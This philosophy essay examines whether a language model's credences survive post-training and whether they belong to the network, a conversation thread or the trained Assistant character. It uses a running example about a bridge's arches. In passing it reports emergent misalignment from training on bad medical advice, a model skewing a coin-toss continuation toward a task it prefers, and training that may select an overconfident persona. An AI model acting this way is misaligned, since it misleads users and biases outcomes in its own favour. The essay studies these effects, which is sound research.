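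The linear map of Tan and colleagues comes closest to finding an old credence inside a new model, but it reads the final layer, whose activations in a standard language model go only to the output layer. If the output layer does not use the moderate estimate, nothing else in the network can, and the estimate is like the engineer's unread list. It could still count as a surviving credence under the presence version. Under the role version, it could count only if the same estimate also existed in an earlier layer and affected other conclusions there, which the experiment did not test.

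On the dispositional criterion, the map matters less than what the assistant does when asked for a probability. Tan and colleagues found that Llama's stated confidence on a set of real search queries had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.45 for its token probabilities, although the two were about equally poor on TriviaQA. Getting the stated confidence required neither a map nor a copy of the base model. If the assistant also declined to pay 80 cents for the ticket on the seven arches, that would be stronger evidence that it now has a credence of 0.7 than any number an outsider could reconstruct.

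## Whether a surviving credence belongs to the network or to its trained character

A credence survives post-training only if whatever held it before still holds it afterwards. With people, it is usually clear who holds a credence: the historian who gave the seven arches a credence of 0.7 last year is the same person who gives them 0.89 today. But "the model" can mean the network's weights, the running network, or the assistant character that users talk to, and not all of these exist both before and after post-training.

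### What the credence could belong to

The obvious place to locate a standing credence is in the weights, because post-training changes their values without replacing the network. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks instead what a user converses with. He concludes that it is a thread, a series of running copies of the model in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025) sets out Chalmers's argument in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Weights are only numbers and produce nothing until hardware runs them. The hardware doesn't qualify either, because a data centre runs many conversations on the same processors and can move a conversation between them. A running copy of the model can outlast a move between machines, but the software can switch models mid-conversation without seeming to replace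 the interlocutor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though machines around the world maintain it.

If credences belong to threads, they hardly ever survive post-training, because hardly any conversation continues through it. Engineers could make an exception by starting a conversation with the base model and passing its history to the post-trained one. The same thread might then put 0.7 on the seven arches before post-training and 0.89 after, which is about as close as a model can come to the historian's change of mind. In a comment on the pauldfr newsletter, Simon Goldstein similarly assigns beliefs to agents that last roughly as long as one conversation, and thinks it misguided to look for a single set of beliefs for a whole model.

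Some agents persist across conversations because they keep written records. For such an agent, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in its memory file, which the language model reads when planning. Suppose the file contains "The bridge probably had seven arches (70%)", and the developers replace the underlying model with its post-trained version. The agent could keep its old credence even if the new weights did not encode it at all.

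The credence could also belong to the character, or to a part of the system that only some prompts activate, such as whatever responds to the unfinished guidebook page.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. In their account, a conversation begins with a range of characters who could have produced the text so far, and each new word narrows that range.

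They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. When a chatbot plays, it makes up answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object. It never had one in mind. (Shanahan and colleagues note that it could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden monologue.)

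A model that answers "seven" in 70 runs out of 100 may likewise not have committed to any answer. In 70 runs it plays someone who is sure there are seven arches, and in 30 it plays someone who is sure of another number. None of these characters has a credence of 0.7. Neither does the simulator if, as Shanahan and colleagues hold, it has no beliefs or goals of its own and there is no authentic voice behind the characters. On this view, post-training had no credence to remove.

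*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) softens this position. It still advises against taking talk of belief literally for simple chatbots, but allows that the difference between playing a believer and being one may shrink as agents gain abilities such as a lasting memory.

An example from Shanahan and colleagues (2023) also suggests that a simulator is more than its characters. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. They explain this as the model playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But every well-informed character would make the same mistake, because they all draw on the same information.

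### Predicting writers and estimating facts

Whether a base model has credences of its own depends on what it uses to predict writers. Let c be an internal estimate that the bridge had seven arches. Let h be the chance that a certain kind of writer puts "seven" if that is correct, and f the chance that they put it if it is wrong. Then:

P(writes "seven") = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Suppose c is 0.8. For a careful guidebook author with h = 0.85 and f = 0.10, the probability is 0.70. For a careless one with h = 0.50 and f = 0.25, it is 0.45. For a habitual liar with h = 0.05 and f = 0.50, it is 0.14. The three predictions differ, although all three use the same estimate of the bridge. That estimate, 0.8, is the credence that might survive post-training, and it does not equal any of the predictions.

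A network could also produce these three numbers without any estimate of the bridge, if it had learned separately how often each kind of writer uses "seven". Researchers could tell the difference by steering. Raising c should make "seven" more likely from the guidebook authors and less likely from the liar, whereas raising a state that merely favoured the word "seven" would make it more likely from all three.

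A defender of the role-play view could accept such a state and still call it machinery rather than belief. Hofweber and colleagues would also object that prediction is the only standard the state has to meet. But if the state responds to evidence about the bridge and shapes what the network infers for every kind of writer, it does much of what the role version requires, and for no particular character. I would therefore not dismiss a base model's credences just because it was trained only to predict people.

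### The Assistant as a character in a story

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the idea of characters to explain post-training. In their view, a network first learns to simulate many people and fictional beings, and post-training then refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to do so for the Assistant, as one would for a character in a novel.

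They give a short story that a base model completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To write this, the network has to track both David's plan and Linda's ignorance of it. An old credence could survive in the same way. The network might give the seven arches a credence of 0.7 while it writes lines for an Assistant who is sure of them, just as an actor may know who is hiding behind the curtain while playing a character who doesn't.

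Which evidence counts also depends on whether the belief is attributed to the network or to the Assistant. How the network continues the unfinished guidebook page is evidence of what the network believes, but it is irrelevant to what the Assistant believes, because the Assistant does not speak there. The Assistant's answers are also evidence about the network, but they come from only one way of using it.

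A rough version of the Assistant exists before post-training, since developers can get one by showing a base model some sample conversations. Researchers could ask this early Assistant about the bridge. If it gave 0.7 and the post-trained one gave 0.89, we could say that the character had changed its opinion, unless post-training had altered it so much that it was a different character with the same name.

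Marks and colleagues predict the effects of training by asking what character would give the answers it rewards. In one experiment they mention, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as a person from the nineteenth century might. Firm answers about medieval bridges could come from an expert with good grounds for confidence or from someone who habitually overstates. If training selects the expert, the Assistant's credence is 0.89 and it will pay 89 cents for the ticket. If training selects the person who overstates, the Assistant's credence is still 0.7 and only its manner has changed.

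They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the network is neutral, like an operating system on which characters run. At the other, it has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, in which case a hidden credence would resemble the frightened Muscovite's. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might select which character the network plays. If it selected a confident character whenever a user asked a factual question, the answers would change even though no credence had changed in the network or in any of its characters.

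When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This is a reason to expect older estimates to show up in plain text. But the Assistant's preferences can also affect text that is not the Assistant's. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the task it likes, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So if the guidebook page also yielded 0.89, the network's estimate might have changed, or the Assistant's firmness might have spread to other texts.

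### Playing a character and being one

Chalmers offers a way to describe the Assistant without deciding whether it has a mind. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. As Chalmers admits, the definition is easy to meet, and even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some quasi-beliefs. Like Schwitzgebel's belief*, the term lets us compare a model before and after training without deciding whether it is conscious.

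According to *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers also holds that Claude realises the Assistant rather than playing it, meaning that Claude really has the character's states. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, connect this to the character's persistence. If a network always does what the Assistant would do, an interpreter gains nothing by positing a player behind the character. They add that nobody has established how persistent a character must be for this to hold. Jack Lindsey objects that the same network can also write lines for John F. Kennedy, and that it would be odd to say it realises Kennedy.

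*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the two characters differ because only one has expectations that match what the system encounters. A system that takes itself to be Kennedy will find that it cannot sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and that it knows programming languages he never saw. A system that takes itself to be an AI assistant will encounter users and software tools, as it expects. This is a good reason to treat the Assistant as more than one role among many. It gives less support to the Assistant's particular opinions, because hardly anything in a model's environment would correct its credence in the seven arches if that credence were 0.89 and ought to be 0.7.

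Congdon gives less weight to the Assistant's persistence, because a prompt to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs. To Congdon, this suggests a prediction that depends heavily on context rather than a psychological state. But people can also start playing villains suddenly. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. Her partner Callum predicts the Queen's behaviour from the Queen's mental states, but he also thinks Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. Roberta's sudden change into a cruel character doesn't show that she has no opinions of her own, though the cruelty isn't evidence of what they are.

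These disagreements complicate the representational criterion. Berger and Dung point out that a belief state found in a network may be the network's own belief or its representation of what a character believes. In the bridge example, the first would mean that the bridge had seven arches, and the second that the Assistant thinks so. The two states should have different effects. In a story where the Assistant gives its opinion and a surveyor then counts the arches, the surveyor's count should depend on the state about the bridge.

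### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a network that plays a character comes to treat the character's beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures and five generic types from various periods, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. A probe should score both sets alike if the network tracks only the facts, but should score the believed statements as truer if the character's beliefs have affected what the network treats as true.

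Sturgeon and colleagues created the characters in four ways: a descriptive prompt, a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers, supervised training on 300 in-character answers, and Open Character Training. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own, and then to describe itself as the character would. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow data, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

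The model answered every question about identity in character when prompted, and 98.4% of them after supervised training. But supervised training moved the statements the character believed by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. They ended at 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, and most of that score predates the training. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model stood by 14% of the believed statements, and it often backed down while staying in character. Playing the character did affect believed and rejected statements differently. Probe scores fell less for the believed statements, and the model defended only 0.5% of the rejected ones.

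Open Character Training had a deeper effect than supervised training. The model defended 62% of the believed statements and reasoned from them 70% of the time, compared with 34.5% after supervised training. In the probe, believed statements rose by 0.20 relative to rejected ones. The model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. These effects were clearest in the larger of the two models tested.

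Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores most, although the comparison is loose because the statements were different. Scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end, and the model defended 56% of a wider set of false claims, even though its training on medical advice had nothing to do with them. Training a model to behave in a certain way can therefore change what its network treats as true on subjects the training never mentioned, so it is risky to assume that a reward for firm answers affects only tone.

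A separate probe could distinguish believed from rejected statements along a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. This would be expected if a network stores "Darwin would accept this" separately from "this is so", though the probe may have picked up something else, such as how plausible a claim seemed in its day. Sturgeon and colleagues also concede that their truth probes might track plausibility or coherence rather than belief. They applied the probes to statements in the user's turn, but placing the statements in the model's own turn made little difference.

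The experiment supports the actor comparison for prompts and light training, but weakens it for deeper training. It cannot show whether the Assistant is more like the lightly or the deeply trained characters, because each character was a role added to a model that was already an assistant. Ordinary post-training uses far more than 300 examples, so the Assistant may well be closer to the deeply trained characters. The experiment also used plainly false statements rather than uncertain ones, so this kind of test might not reveal whether a credence that moved from 0.7 to 0.89 belonged to the network or to the character.

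### One subject with an access table

A single believer can hold conflicting credences. David Lewis, for example, had conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. His beliefs were fragmented, and different parts of them guided him on different occasions.

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) makes this idea precise. Someone may know a word yet be unable to produce it as the answer to a puzzle. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a mind by an access table, which assigns a body of information to each purpose or elicitation condition, rather than by a single body of information. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) extends the approach to degrees of belief. A person has a credence function for each condition in which they might make a choice, and they maximise expected utility using the function for the condition they are in.

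For the post-trained model, part of such a table might look like this:

| Statement about the bridge | Plain-text continuation | Chat answer | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had seven arches | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| It had a toll-house | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| It had a chapel | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A dispositionalist can accept the table, if extended to enough conditions, as a complete account of the model's opinions. The table gives the answer a user will get and the price the model will pay. On this view, as with Geraldine, there is no further question about which column holds the real credence, and the old credence of 0.7 survives in one column and is gone from the other two.

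Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this kind of fragmentation only restates the data and doesn't explain what keeps the fragments apart, whereas their own theory of separate stores does. The objection is a little harsh, because a credence function combined with a goal predicts choices that nobody has observed yet. But it is fair to ask why the columns differ. In log-odds, every chat answer in this table is 2.5 times the plain-text figure, and every bet is 1.5 times that figure. Three estimates and two multipliers produce all nine numbers, so the model may well have a single estimate for each statement, which different formats exaggerate by different amounts. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a similar distinction between a divided set of beliefs and limits on how a thinker processes them.

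If the row for the toll-house read 0.60, 0.30 and 0.65, no single multiplier could fit both that row and the others, and separate estimates would be more likely. The earlier question about the seven arches and a coin landing heads is another check. A chat answer of about 0.45 would suggest a separate credence of 0.89, while an answer of 0.18 would suggest that chat answers exaggerate an underlying estimate of 0.7.

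The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but still a crude simplification. The columns of an access table are particularly difficult to define for language models, because every rewording of a question and every role could have its own. A model playing Darwin will assert that the aether exists, but it usually drops the claim when challenged, so it would be misleading to record the claim as something the model believes under one condition. An access table works only if one can first separate what a system believes under a condition from what it is pretending to believe.

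### When a second subject helps

In the example, the Assistant gives both the chat answer and the bet. The difference between 0.89 and 0.78 must therefore be a division within the character, rather than between the Assistant and the network, whether one calls that division fragmentation or in-between belief.

Positing a second subject is useful when a model's divergent answers follow from what one particular person would think. If we know the model is playing Darwin, we can predict that it will accept the aether and deny knowing about DNA, whereas in an access table we would have to list each answer separately. There should also be signs that the network keeps using another estimate, as it does when it writes about Linda and David, because otherwise positing a second subject only renames a column of the table.

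These conditions are harder to meet for an ordinary assistant answering a factual question. Its developers want the character to know what the network knows, so a division between character and network explains few of its answers. The coin tosses also suggest that the Assistant's traits affect text outside its own lines. I would start with a single system and an access table, look for the mechanism that produces the columns, and add a second believer only where that fails.

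Researchers could check this for the bridge by keeping the chat format but replacing the Assistant with a cautious, equally well-informed local librarian. If the librarian also gave 0.89, the format would be the likelier cause, and there would be no reason to call the figure the Assistant's opinion. If the librarian gave 0.7, and bet and reasoned accordingly, that would suggest that the network had kept the old estimate and that post-training had given only the Assistant a new one. This result would not be conclusive, because the network might have lowered the figure merely to suit a cautious speaker. Repeating the test with a librarian known for bold opinions would help rule that out.
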